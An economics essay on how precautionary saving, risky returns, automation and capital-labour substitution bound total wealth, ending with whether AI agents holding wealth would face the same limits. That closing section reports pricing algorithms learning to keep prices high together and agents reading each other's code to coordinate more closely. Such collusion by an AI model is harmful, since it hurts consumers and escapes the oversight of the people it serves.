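Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu (2015), in *The wealth distribution in Bewley economies with capital income risk*, give each saver a return that varies by luck from year to year, independently of everyone else's. Let R be 1 plus this return. People cannot borrow, and γ is at least 1. As savers get richer, their pay matters less, and the share of wealth that they keep each year approaches

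μ = [β·E(R^(1−γ))]^(1/γ).

A very large fortune is therefore multiplied by about μR each year. The average of μR must be below 1, so that large fortunes shrink on average, and βR must sometimes exceed 1, so that a lucky saver's fortune can keep growing.

These conditions also determine the Pareto exponent. Suppose the share of people with wealth above x is C·x^(−ζ). To be above x next year, a rich person whose wealth is multiplied by μR must be above x/(μR) now. Averaging over luck, next year's share is C·x^(−ζ)·E[(μR)^ζ]. The distribution reproduces itself only if

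E[(μR)^ζ] = 1.

With γ = 1 and β = 0.96, μ is also 0.96. If savers gain 30% or lose 25% each year with equal probability, the average return is 2.5%, well below the discount rate of 4.17%. A large fortune is multiplied each year by either 1.248 or 0.72, so it shrinks by 1.6% a year on average. But about one saver in a thousand has ten good years in a row, which multiply a large fortune about ninefold. The equation gives an exponent of about 1.45, close to that of the actual wealth distribution.

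Benhabib and colleagues prove that the exponent is above 1 and that fortunes have no upper bound. Average wealth is still finite, because the number of people at each higher level falls faster than their wealth rises. In Aiyagari's economy, by contrast, wealth has an upper limit. Risky returns also move people up and down the distribution, since bad returns can shrink large fortunes and people who have run out of savings can save again from their pay. In *The Distribution of Wealth and Fiscal Policy*, Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu study families that pass on wealth through inheritance, and again find that risky returns rather than risky pay determine how common the largest fortunes are.

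The 2015 result assumes that a person's luck this year is unrelated to their luck next year. Benhabib and colleagues call this restrictive, since some families may have better investment opportunities for generations. They also extend the model so that people can hold a safe asset. Very rich people then keep a constant share of their wealth in the risky asset, and the distribution has the same shape. With a safe asset available, making the risky one more volatile can reduce inequality, because people hold less of it.

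### A low safe rate with less capital

In Aiyagari's economy, a lower interest rate always means more capital. Angeletos (2007) shows in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Investment Risk and Aggregate Saving* that this is not always true when the risk comes from investment. Each household in his model earns a safe wage and owns a business whose productivity varies randomly. A household can invest capital only in its own business, but it can borrow and lend at a safe rate.

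Uncertainty about the business makes people want more savings, which pushes the safe rate below ρ, as uncertain pay does in the basic models. But it also makes them reluctant to invest in the business. They invest only if the average return on business capital is higher than the safe rate, and this return can be above ρ.

The simplest case is one in which people save the same share of their total wealth whatever the return. Total wealth here includes the present value of future wages. It stays constant only if its average return equals ρ:

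φ × average business return + (1 − φ) × safe rate = ρ,

where φ is the share of savers' total wealth that is in their businesses. Since the business return must be higher than the safe rate, one is above ρ and the other below it. In Angeletos' main example, the business return is 6.4% and the safe rate 3.4%, which implies that φ is about a quarter.

In general, investment risk lowers the capital stock if people are willing enough to move consumption from one year to another. Economists measure this willingness by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. It equals 1/γ in the usual utility function, but Angeletos lets it differ from 1/γ. Capital is below its full-insurance level if the elasticity is above approximately

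φ/(2 − φ).

More risk works like a lower return, so the substitution effect reduces saving and the income effect raises it. When the business is a small part of total wealth, the income effect is weak because most of that wealth is unaffected.

Angeletos estimates that the threshold is about 0.2 if he matches the large share of American consumption that comes from people who save nothing. Even if half of savers' total wealth were in private businesses, it would be only 0.33. Estimates of the elasticity itself vary widely, but most of those he cites for wealthy people are around 1. His main example uses Aiyagari's technology and discount factor, γ = 3, an elasticity of 1 and business returns with a standard deviation of 20%:

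| Economy | Safe rate | Average business return | Change in saving rate (points) | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurance | 4.2% | 4.2% | – | – |
| Main example | 3.4% | 6.4% | −3.8 | −9% |
| Standard deviation of 40% | 2.8% | 10.7% | −8.4 | −22% |
| Elasticity of 1/3 | 2.9% | 5.6% | −2.6 | −6% |
| Main example with a safe business sector | 3.9% | 5.7% | −2.0 | −8% |

With an elasticity of 1/3, the model has the usual utility function with γ = 3. Angeletos compares this case with one of Aiyagari's in which uncertain pay creates a similar amount of risk to people's total wealth. In Aiyagari's case, the saving rate rises by only about 0.24 percentage points, less than a tenth of the fall in Angeletos's. The effect is larger in Angeletos's model partly because people who grow richer also put more into their businesses, so their risk grows with their wealth. Lower investment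 also reduces wages, which makes people less willing to take risks and lowers investment further.

The last row adds companies whose owners can spread their risk, such as publicly traded ones. The low safe rate leads these companies to use more capital per worker than they would under full insurance. Total capital therefore falls by 16%, compared with 24% in the main example. But output falls almost as much as before, because capital and workers move from risky businesses to safer and less productive ones.

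The size of these effects is uncertain because there are no good measurements of how risky private businesses are for their owners. Angeletos regards 20% as cautious, since the yearly return on a single company's shares has a standard deviation of about 50%. Their direction also depends on what else people own. Francisco Covas simulated a similar economy and often found more capital than under full insurance, which Angeletos attributes mainly to a low elasticity and the lack of a safe asset. Without wages or a safe asset, φ is 1, and the threshold rises to 1.

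### When families can lose everything

Every business owner in Angeletos' model keeps some wealth after a bad year, if only their future wages. In his main model, wealth keeps becoming more unequal because nothing pulls large fortunes back towards the average. The basic model in *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) stops this by having a fraction p of households lose all their savings each year and start again with only their future pay. Pay is safe in this model, and everyone earns the same return, r.

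A household might lose its wealth because its only business becomes worthless or an heir spends the family fortune. It has the same effect on total wealth when people die without leaving an inheritance or new people arrive with no wealth.

Let K be average savings and w the average wage. Future wages are worth w/r, so average total wealth is K + w/r. A household that avoids a loss increases its total wealth at the rate (r − ρ)/γ, as Ramsey's families do. Losses remove pK a year. In a steady state, the additions equal the losses:

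[(r − ρ)/γ]·(K + w/r) = pK.

Rearranging this, and multiplying the top and bottom of the resulting fraction by r, gives

r − ρ = pγ × rK/(rK + w).

The last fraction is the net capital share, the share of income after depreciation that goes to owners of capital. It is positive, so r is above ρ. At r = ρ, households would not add to their savings, and losses would eventually leave the economy with no capital. The return has to be high enough for the remaining households to replace what others lose.

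Desired wealth now becomes infinite at r = ρ + pγ instead of at r = ρ. This is the limit that Bouché and Pakhnin found for a growing population, with p in place of the population growth rate. How far r exceeds ρ depends on capital's share of income. If wages provide most income, households own little relative to what they earn, and modest saving is enough to replace the losses, but if capital provides most income, the remaining fortunes must grow almost as fast as others disappear.

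The same model gives the distribution of wealth. A household starts with w/r and after t years without a loss has (w/r)·e^(gt), where g is (r − ρ)/γ. The fraction of households that go this long without a loss is e^(−pt). Combining the two, the share of households with more than m times the starting amount is m^(−p/g). The Pareto exponent is therefore p/g, which equals 1 divided by the net capital share. With p = 4% and γ = 2, and equal wages for everyone, the formulas give:

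| Net capital share | r − ρ (points) | Yearly growth of fortunes without a loss | Pareto exponent | Income share of the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8% | 5 | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.6% | 2.5 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 2.4% | 1.67 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 3.2% | 1.25 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 7.6 | 3.8% | 1.05 | 79% |

As the net capital share approaches 1, r − ρ approaches 8 percentage points and the growth rate of fortunes approaches 4% a year, the rate at which households lose them. The Pareto exponent approaches 1, and in the limit average wealth, measured in years of pay, is infinite.

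Here the discount rate ρ is ordinary impatience plus p, because households that might lose everything put less weight on the future benefits of saving. If ordinary impatience is 1% and p is 4%, then ρ is 5%, and at a net capital share of 0.2, r is 6.6%, or 1.6 points above ρ. When the losses come from failed businesses, part of that return only makes up for the failures. The average return after losses is then r − p, or 2.6%, which is also 1.6 points above ordinary impatience.

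With the technology of the earlier examples and ρ = 4.17%, the equilibrium return is about 5.7%. Capital is about 4.5 units per worker, or 17% less than the 5.45 units firms would use if r equaled ρ.

### Automation and returns since 1980

Moll and colleagues developed their model to study automation, modelled as machines taking over tasks people used to do. Firms then want more capital relative to labour, and the capital share rises. Under full insurance, r would return to ρ in the long run and the whole productivity gain would go to wages. If households can lose their fortunes, the higher capital share raises r permanently, so part of the gain goes to owners of capital. If p is high enough, average wages fall.

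In their example, p is 4.5% and automation raises the capital share before depreciation from 34.5% to 43%, as happened in the United States between 1980 and 2014. The return on wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%, and capital increases by 15% relative to output. Average wages end up about 1% lower, partly because this kind of automation raises productivity by only about 2.5%.

The basic model makes top incomes far too equal. At a net capital share of 0.2, it gives a Pareto exponent of 5, while Moll and colleagues put the actual exponent for income at about 1.4. They therefore add growth, risky businesses and safe bonds. In a growing economy, inequality at the top depends on what they call the return gap, the amount by which the return on investors' wealth exceeds ρ + γg, where g is now the economy's growth rate.

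They estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, and the return gap by 1.5 to 3.5 points. From 1960 to 2020, the safe interest rate fell by 3 points. Investors' returns could rise while the safe rate fell because rich investors borrow to buy business capital, which has earned more while borrowing has become cheaper. The return gap rose more than the return itself because expected growth fell.

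These estimates support the claim that the return gap has risen, but they do not show that automation raised it. Moll and colleagues point out that higher profit margins or lower taxes on capital would affect returns and top fortunes in the same way. Their model assumes that automation caused the entire fall in labour's share of income. With that assumption, the return gap rises from 4 to 5.2 points, and top income inequality rises by about 70% of its actual increase. Wages fall by 10% for workers a quarter of the way up the wage distribution, while the incomes of the richest 0.1% rise by 55%. However, top incomes rise much more slowly in the model than they did in the United States.

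### Risks that lower the return and risks that raise it

A risk pushes the return r below or above ρ depending on whether savings help when it strikes. Savings help someone who has just lost their income, so income risk pushes r below ρ. A larger reserve doesn't help if the loss would take all of a household's savings, so this risk gives households no reason to save more. These losses also keep reducing total wealth, and households will rebuild it only if r is above ρ.

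Risky returns can have either effect, because people lose only part of what they own in a bad year. They lower the safe rate, since safe savings still help after a bad year. The average return on risky capital can be above ρ if people have enough other wealth and are willing enough to move consumption over time, as in Angeletos' main example. It is below ρ in the model of Benhabib and colleagues, where people have no safe asset.

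Real households can lose both their incomes and their fortunes. Precautionary saving should then make r lower than Moll and colleagues' formula gives, but it need not push r below ρ. In the typical version of Aiyagari's economy, uncertain pay lowers the interest rate by about 0.16 percentage points. In the example with the same technology and p = 4%, the loss of fortunes raises it by about 1.5 percentage points. These figures come from separate calculations, but they suggest that even a modest rate of loss can outweigh the precautionary effect. Total wealth then stays finite when r is above ρ, as long as it is below ρ + pγ.

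## When capital can replace labour and returns stop falling

Because the number of workers in Aiyagari's economy is fixed, the return on capital falls as savers accumulate more capital. If machines could do the workers' jobs, the return might stop falling before it reached the discount rate, ρ, and savers would go on accumulating capital for ever.

### A floor under the return

Economists measure how easily capital replaces labour by the elasticity of substitution, ε. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of renting machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, ε is 2. The production function of the earlier sections, k^α, has an ε of 1. For any other constant value, output per worker is

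y = [θk^((ε−1)/ε) + 1 − θ]^(ε/(ε−1)),

where θ is the weight on capital. One more unit of capital then adds

θ·(y/k)^(1/ε)

to output, so the return depends on what happens to y/k, output per unit of capital, as capital grows. Dividing the production function by k gives

y/k = [θ + (1 − θ)·k^(−(ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1)).

The second term in the brackets comes from workers. If ε is above 1, it shrinks to zero as capital grows, and y/k settles at θ^(ε/(ε−1)). Putting this into the expression for the extra output gives the same number, so an additional machine always adds more than

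θ^(ε/(ε−1)).

If ε is 1 or less, y/k falls to zero and there is no such floor.

With θ = 0.36 and ε = 2, the floor is 0.36², or 12.96%. After depreciation of 8%, the return cannot fall below 4.96%. Savers with a discount rate of 4.17% accumulate wealth without limit at that return, so the economy has no stationary equilibrium. With ε = 1.5, the floor is 0.36³, or 4.67%, which is −3.3% after depreciation. The return can then fall below the discount rate, and total wealth is finite.

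The table shows where capital would stop under full insurance, where r equals ρ:

| ε | Lowest possible return after depreciation | Capital per worker | Capital's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8% | 5.45 | 36% |
| 1.25 | −7.4% | 10.2 | 47% |
| 1.5 | −3.3% | 24.2 | 62% |
| 1.9 | 3.6% | about 2,200 | 96% |
| 2 | 5.0% | no limit | approaches 100% |
| 3 | 13.6% | no limit | approaches 100% |

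The dividing line is at an ε of about 1.94, or 1.74 for savers with a discount rate of 1%. Just below the line, capital is finite but very large. At ε = 1.9, workers receive only 4% of output, but output is so much larger that their wages are about ten times as high as at ε = 1.

Near the line, the return also responds very little to saving. At ε = 1.9, capital would have to almost double to lower the interest rate by 0.16 percentage points, whereas a 2% rise in capital is enough in the typical version of Aiyagari's economy.

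Easy substitution also removes the upper limit on the capital stock that output can maintain, which was 51.8 units per worker at ε = 1. If ε is above about 1.68, output per unit of capital never falls to 8%, so there is always enough output to replace the machines that wear out.

### Why easier substitution is not enough

The weight θ depends on the units used to measure capital and labour. The table is based on one unit of capital per worker producing one unit of output. A machine then earns 36% a year before depreciation, compared with 12.17% in the full-insurance economy of the earlier sections.

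A version of the floor that does not depend on units uses two things that economists can observe:

floor = rental rate today × (capital's share today)^(1/(ε−1)).

In the full-insurance economy, the rental rate is 12.17% and capital's share is 36%. If ε were 2 from there on, the floor on the rental rate would be 0.1217 × 0.36, or 4.4%. That is −3.6% after depreciation, so savers would stop accumulating capital, even though the same values of ε and the capital share led to endless accumulation before.

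In fact, no finite ε would be high enough. The return already equals ρ in this economy, and if it falls at all as capital grows, people stop saving. Machines must also become more productive. If better technology lets each machine do the work of B old ones at the same cost, the floor becomes B times as high. It exceeds ρ + δ if

B > (1/capital's share)^(1/(ε−1)).

With a capital share of 36%, machines would have to become 2.8 times as productive if ε is 2, 7.7 times if it is 1.5, and 60 times if it is 1.25. Technology that only makes workers more productive does not raise the floor, because workers add almost nothing to output per machine once machines are abundant enough.

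### An economy without falling returns

The simplest economy with a constant return is the AK model, in which output is A·k and production uses no labour. The interest rate is A − δ however much people save. If people face no risk, their consumption grows by about (r − ρ)/γ a year, as it does for Ramsey's families. The exact annual growth factor is [β(1 + r)]^(1/γ).

With A = 16%, δ = 8% and γ = 2, the interest rate is 8% and the economy grows by 1.8% a year for ever. People save 61% of output, mostly to replace worn-out capital. Technology determines the interest rate in this model and growth adjusts to it, whereas in the usual growth model technology determines the growth rate, g, and the interest rate adjusts to ρ + γg.

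Endless accumulation can be slow. In the example with θ = 0.36 and ε = 2, the return approaches 4.96%, so growth approaches a rate below 0.8% a year if γ is 1, and half that rate if γ is 2. At the faster rate, the economy takes about 90 years to double.

Suppose that machines can do everything workers do, so that output per person is A·k plus a fixed wage and the return on capital, r, is constant. People's pay is still uncertain. If r is below ρ, each saver wants a finite reserve, and the capital stock is the sum of these reserves. Greater income risk then increases capital without lowering the return. If r is at or above ρ, nothing limits the capital stock.

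Risky returns can speed up growth. If each saver in the example above earns either 28% or −12% with equal probability instead of a guaranteed 8%, and cannot spread this risk, average growth doubles to 3.6%. People with γ above 1 save more when returns are risky, and their extra saving no longer lowers the return. With γ below 1, the same risk would slow growth.

### How easily capital has replaced labour so far

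Most estimates of ε for existing economies are below 1. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) cites a survey by Chirinko that centres on 0.4 to 0.6, and estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval built up from data on individual firms. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate about 1.3, which economists have used to explain labour's falling share of income. Even with that value, machines in the example economy would have to become about 30 times as productive for the floor to exceed ρ + δ.

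The largest review, by Knoblach and colleagues in 2019, covers 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel say the review shows very robustly that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add other evidence. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to pay a smaller share of income to the owners of capital. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. If capital could already sustain growth without more labour, each improvement in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

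These estimates describe machines that firms have already used. How well the estimates apply to the future depends on how capital replaces labour. Ray and Mookherjee (2021) show that capital accumulation alone can keep lowering labour's share of income, even if capital hardly replaces labour in any single sector. An elasticity measured within sectors can therefore be a poor guide to the whole economy.

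New machines can also take over tasks that no machine could do before. Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as complements in their growth accounting, so the weakest tasks hold back total output. They calculate that if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, almost all productivity growth in the private business sector through 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did.

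Direct estimates for AI are scarce. Yango assumes a deliberately high elasticity of 2 between labour and AI capital, such as software and the equipment that runs it. In Yango's model, AI capital still raises wages as long as this elasticity is below about 3, because AI and workers together make better use of other capital. Higher AI productivity raises the return on all capital, and on AI capital most of all. Longer lives lower returns because people save more for retirement. Better AI may therefore offset the effect of more saving for some time. But the AI improvements in this model are temporary, so it cannot show whether returns would stay high as capital kept growing.

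### When no essential task needs people

Returns can stop falling even if tasks cannot replace one another at all. Suppose each unit of output requires one unit of task 1 and one unit of task 2. There are 100 workers, and each can do one unit of either task. A computer can do one unit of task 1 with each unit of computing power.

If computers cannot do task 2, output cannot exceed 100. Once computers do all of task 1 and every worker does task 2, more computing power adds nothing to output, and all income goes to the workers.

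Now suppose computers can also do task 2, but need 10 units of computing power for each unit. Once output has reached 100, each further unit takes 11 units of computing power, 1 for the first task and 10 for the second. If Q is total computing power, output is

(Q + 10 × 100)/11.

An extra unit of computing power now adds 1/11 to output, however much there already is. Each worker does work that would otherwise take 10 units of computing power, and so earns the value of those units, 10/11. With no computing power, the workers would divide their time between the two tasks and earn 1/2 each. Wages therefore rise from 1/2 to 10/11 and then stop rising. When Q reaches 10,000, output is 1,000 and labour's share of it is about 9%.

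This is a small version of the model in Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*. Restrepo assumes that computers become able to do all valuable work at some finite cost, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand if output is to keep growing, and accessory work, which need not. Energy production, logistics and science might be bottlenecks, and fine dining and the arts accessory. He proves that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some accessory work to themselves. Output then has the form

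A × (computing power + people's work, measured in computing power).

The price of using computing power settles at A, which is above zero, and labour's share of income falls to zero.

Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. At the lower figure for the brain, 8 billion people have a combined capacity about 80,000 times that of the computers. Even if computers could do everything, labour's share would therefore become negligible only after computing power had grown enormously.

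Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given instead of deriving it from saving. If savers had to buy computing power at a price of p per unit, and each unit earned A and lost 30% of its value each year, savers with a discount rate ρ of 4.17% would keep adding to it only if A/p stayed above about 34%. His model therefore puts a floor under the return, but it does not show that the floor is above ρ.

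Research could raise this floor. In Restrepo's model, when computers can do scientific work, output grows 1 + 1/β_s times as fast as computing power, where β_s measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β_s is 2 and computing power grows by 10% a year, output grows by 15%. Output growth still does not become explosive unless the growth of computing power does.

### The end of a self-correcting process

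Trammell and Patel use this kind of reasoning to revive the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth inequality keeps growing unless something interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because when the wealthy accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose, so their share of total income did not keep growing.

Full automation would end this correction. Full automation here means that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. Some people may still work, even at high wages, but nothing that people value depends on their work. Additional robots would then remain useful without more people to operate them, and almost all income would eventually go to the owners of capital.

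Income would then become at least as unequal as the ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If everyone paid the same taxes, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, with no shocks to wealth, they think inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95. The highest income Gini ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

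If people save at different rates and the return does not fall, inequality keeps growing. Suppose two savers have safe returns and γ = 1, with discount rates of 1% and 4%. In Becker's economy, the return falls to the lower discount rate and the less patient saver ends up with nothing. If the return stays at 10%, both get richer, the patient saver at about 9% a year and the other at about 6%. The ratio of the patient saver's wealth to the other's then grows about twentyfold every century, without limit.

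Wealth also depends on how people take risks: among those who save equally and have the same opportunities, nearly all wealth eventually belongs to those who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns, because fast-growing private companies are mostly open only to large investors.

Heirs could still squander fortunes, which might limit total wealth. In Moll and colleagues' model, where a fraction p of families lose their savings each year, wealth becomes unlimited only if the return exceeds ρ + pγ. With p = 4% and γ = 2, that threshold is about 12%. But Trammell and Patel expect trusts and other binding commitments to protect fortunes better, which would lower p. They also point out that much of today's saving comes from young workers preparing for retirement. This saving would disappear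 as labour's share fell, so continued accumulation would depend on owners who live very long or leave their wealth intact to their heirs.

### Whether depreciation would stop it

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that easy substitution does not imply endless accumulation. He explains that capital's share of income can rise to 60% or 80% and stop there. It approaches 100% only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital grows without limit. Capital grows without limit only if its return before depreciation exceeds depreciation plus savers' impatience at every level of capital.

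This is the same condition as a floor above ρ + δ, and Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel need it. Their essay moves from easy substitution to labour's disappearance without showing that the condition holds. This omission may matter less for inequality than for the theory, however. When ε = 1.9, capital stops growing, as Albrecht says it could, but by then its owners receive 96% of output.

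Albrecht also argues that AI could make the condition harder to meet. Rapid progress soon makes existing machines obsolete, so investors need a higher return to make up for the loss in value. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and impatience adds 3%, capital must always earn more than 33% a year.

But the progress that makes old machines obsolete also makes new ones better. Suppose that machines lose 5% of their value a year to physical wear and another 25% because equally capable new ones get 25% cheaper each year. Each unit of output spent on machines then buys a third more capability than the year before. A floor that starts at 13%, as in the example with ε = 2, would within four years exceed the 33% that savers need to cover wear, obsolescence and 3% for impatience. If progress stopped, so would obsolescence, and savers would need only 8%. Obsolescence can therefore delay endless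 accumulation but probably not prevent it, provided that all the capital needed for production gets cheaper, including buildings and power stations as well as chips.

Capital can shrink even after it has replaced labour. If output is A·k and nobody works, this happens when A is 10%, depreciation is 8% and savers' discount rate is 4.17%, because the net return of 2% is below the discount rate. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore goes too far in *Dos Capital* when he dismisses Albrecht's finite capital stock as missing the point because capital has already replaced labour in the scenario under discussion. Still, the condition for capital to keep growing would probably be easy to meet. A robot factory that could build a copy of itself every year would earn about 100% before depreciation, well above even a 33% requirement.

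Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, and calls this "basic math". He doubts their unstated premises, including that people would keep control of the economy, that governments would respect property rights without limit, and that people rather than AI systems would own the capital. These doubts concern who would own the wealth and do not affect the argument that returns could stop falling.

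### Taxing capital when it replaces labour

Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, would be essentially the only way to contain inequality. Albrecht replies that workers would bear the cost for as long as labour still matters. People save only if the return after tax is at least ρ, so a tax eventually shrinks the capital stock until the return before tax is high enough to bring the after-tax return back to ρ. Wages fall because each worker has less capital to work with.

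The better capital replaces labour, the larger this effect is. Suppose the government taxes the return on capital, after depreciation, at 20% in the full-insurance economies from the first table. At ε = 1, capital falls by 12% in the long run and wages by 4.5%. At ε = 1.5, capital falls by 27% and wages by 12%. The revenue would not quite make up for the lost wages in either case, even if workers received all of it.

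Where returns have a floor above ρ, a tax on returns could restore a limit on wealth. With θ = 0.36 and ε = 2, a tax of more than 16% on the net return would eventually push the after-tax return below 4.17%. Savers would then stop accumulating, and growth would stop too. Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would do more harm in such an economy than it does today, because lower saving would permanently reduce growth. They add that in an AK economy, a flat consumption tax with the revenue returned equally to everyone would not discourage saving. It would redistribute income, but ownership of capital would still become more concentrated.

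### Land, energy and materials

Machines also need space, energy and materials. Once they no longer need workers, scarce natural resources become the main reason the return on them might fall. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income. This share is much lower than in the distant past, and they see few signs that it is rising again.

Resources that receive a small share of income today may still become a strong constraint, depending on how easily capital can replace them, for example by recycling materials or getting more energy from the same land. Suppose that after full automation machines earn a rental rate of 30% before depreciation, resources receive 5% of income, and savers stop adding capital when the rental rate falls to 12.17%. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and resources is 1, capital must grow about 70-million-fold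 before savers stop. If the elasticity is 0.5, capital needs to grow only about 12-fold, and by then the owners of resources receive 40% of income.

The low share of resources favours the weaker constraint, since an elasticity of 0.5 would tend to raise their share as capital accumulated. But resource-saving technology could have hidden this effect. Trammell and Patel expect the share to stay low for a long time, and eventually to rise to 100% as solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

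Resource limits would also change what happens to workers. Restrepo finds that total wages are higher after full automation than before AI, because people could leave the AI economy and produce as they did before. He notes that this argument fails if AI uses a finite resource that workers also need. A farm worker without land, for example, could not go back to farming. In a review of research on full automation, Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

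Growth would eventually reach physical limits, whatever the elasticity is today. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing power could reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second in the long run, 10³³ times the present amount. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 110 years. After that, further saving could not add computing power, so the return would fall as it does in an economy where land is the only asset.

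## Whether populations of AI agents would face the same limit

An AI agent is a software system that can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, which may include buying, selling and investing. If many such agents held resources of their own, the household models would imply a limit on their total wealth, given five premises:

1. There are many agents, and none is large enough to move prices.
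2. Their risks are independent of one another and uninsured.
3. They acquire resources by trade, and all of them earn the same return.
4. They discount the future and spend resources on something.
5. The return falls as the total grows.

Each agent would then build up a reserve, the return would settle below the agents' discount rate, and their total wealth would stay finite without any of them aiming for that.

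No published model appears to put AI agents that save for themselves in a Bewley economy, so applying the result to them is an inference. Researchers do use AI programs in these economies, but to represent people. *TaxAI* (2023) replaces Aiyagari's households with learning programs to study tax policy, and *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) builds on the same model. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) mentions two papers from 2025 whose savers are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Hao and Xie gave them two-period saving problems, and Verstyuk and Douglas put them in Krusell and Smith's economy. *AI Financial Advice* lists both papers with research that uses language models to imitate human behaviour. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* defends this use by arguing that training makes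 language models "implicit computational models of humans".

*A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (Garnier, 2026) describes an "Arrow–Debreu–Bewley" economy of AI agents, but the name refers to Bewley's work on economies with infinitely many goods. Garnier's agents are firms, the system that directs them is the only consumer, and nobody saves against bad luck.

### Many small agents or a few large ones

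A single household is too small to move the interest rate, but AI agents might not stay that small. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that several limits on firm size, such as slow communication and workers' dislike of work, are human and need not apply to AI. They cite a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few very large firms.

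Separate agents could also coordinate as if they were a single agent. In experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high together, and Hadfield and Koh cite evidence that this has also happened at German petrol stations. Agents that can read each other's source code could coordinate more closely, because each could make its cooperation depend on what the other's code will do.

Coordination of this kind would probably reduce total saving. Suppose that one block of agents owns all the capital in the example economy, with α = 0.36 and δ = 0.08, and that people do all the work. The block's income before depreciation is αk^α, so one more machine adds

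α²k^(α−1) = α(r + δ).

A small saver would earn r + δ on the same machine. The block earns only 36% of that, because the extra machine lowers the return on all its other machines. It stops adding capital when α(r + δ) − δ equals its discount rate, ρ. If ρ is 4.17%, it stops at 1.10 units per worker, about a fifth of the 5.45 units that small savers would hold under full insurance.

The block could not keep capital scarce if others were free to save. Scarcity would put the interest rate at about 26%, and small savers outside the block would accumulate capital until they brought the rate down. If the block's own agents did all the work, the block would receive the higher wages that extra machines bring, and it would save until r equalled ρ, as small savers do. Total wealth is finite in all these cases, so the limit does not depend on the first premise.

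Size matters more if it raises an agent's own return. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents could learn from the data they generate at work, and that a firm could copy each improvement to all its agents. A bigger firm would then have lower costs. Its return might rise as it grew, even while everyone else's return fell.

### Copies that share their luck

Many AI agents could be copies of one model. Copies with the same goal have little reason to cheat one another, so they could pool their income. Agents that can inspect each other's code and records might also be able to verify one another's incomes, which insurers struggle to do for households. But copies also share flaws and may fail at the same time, which would make pooling less useful.

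If n agents pool their incomes, each with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two of them is c, the variance of income per agent is

σ²·[c + (1 − c)/n].

Pooling removes the second term as n grows but leaves the first. With σ = 20%, the standard deviation of each agent's share is:

| Correlation between agents | No pooling | 100 agents | Unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
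| 0 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, pooling removes almost all of the precautionary motive. The agents are then like fully insured households, so r rises to ρ, and their total wealth is finite and slightly smaller than it would be without pooling.

The other rows are closer to what Hadfield and Koh expect. They warn that firms using copies of the same agent will make mistakes that "do not wash out in the aggregate". Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, which automated trading probably made worse. About $1 trillion of market value disappeared within 15 minutes.

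Common risk also lowers the safe interest rate. If shocks change the pooled group's consumption permanently and have a standard deviation of s, the rate falls by about γ(γ + 1)s²/2. With γ = 2 and an unlimited number of agents, the fall is 1.2 percentage points at a correlation of 0.1 and 6 points at 0.5. But reserves protect a group less well against a common failure, because a thousand failing copies would all try to sell assets at once, while one unlucky household can sell to luckier ones. Total wealth and prices would swing with each common failure, so the agents would have no stationary equilibrium. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that in economies of this kind, the whole distribution of wealth can affect prices, and it keeps changing.

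Copies may not stay alike if each keeps learning from its own experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes simulated savers that start out identical and already know the best policy. As they keep learning, their different histories produce different errors, and they start to respond differently to the same windfall. Agents that keep learning might therefore have more independent risks than copies that never change.

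### Gains from trade and gains from taking

An AI agent cannot legally own anything today. Its earnings belong to a person or company, so the saver is the owner, and the household models apply to owners unchanged. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways the law could treat agents that make contracts. It could require every agent to have a registered human or company that is legally responsible for it, which would preserve the current arrangement. Or it could make agents legal persons that can be sued, in which case they would need assets in their own name for courts to seize. That need would itself give agents a reason to hold reserves, and a required minimum above zero would replace the borrowing limit.

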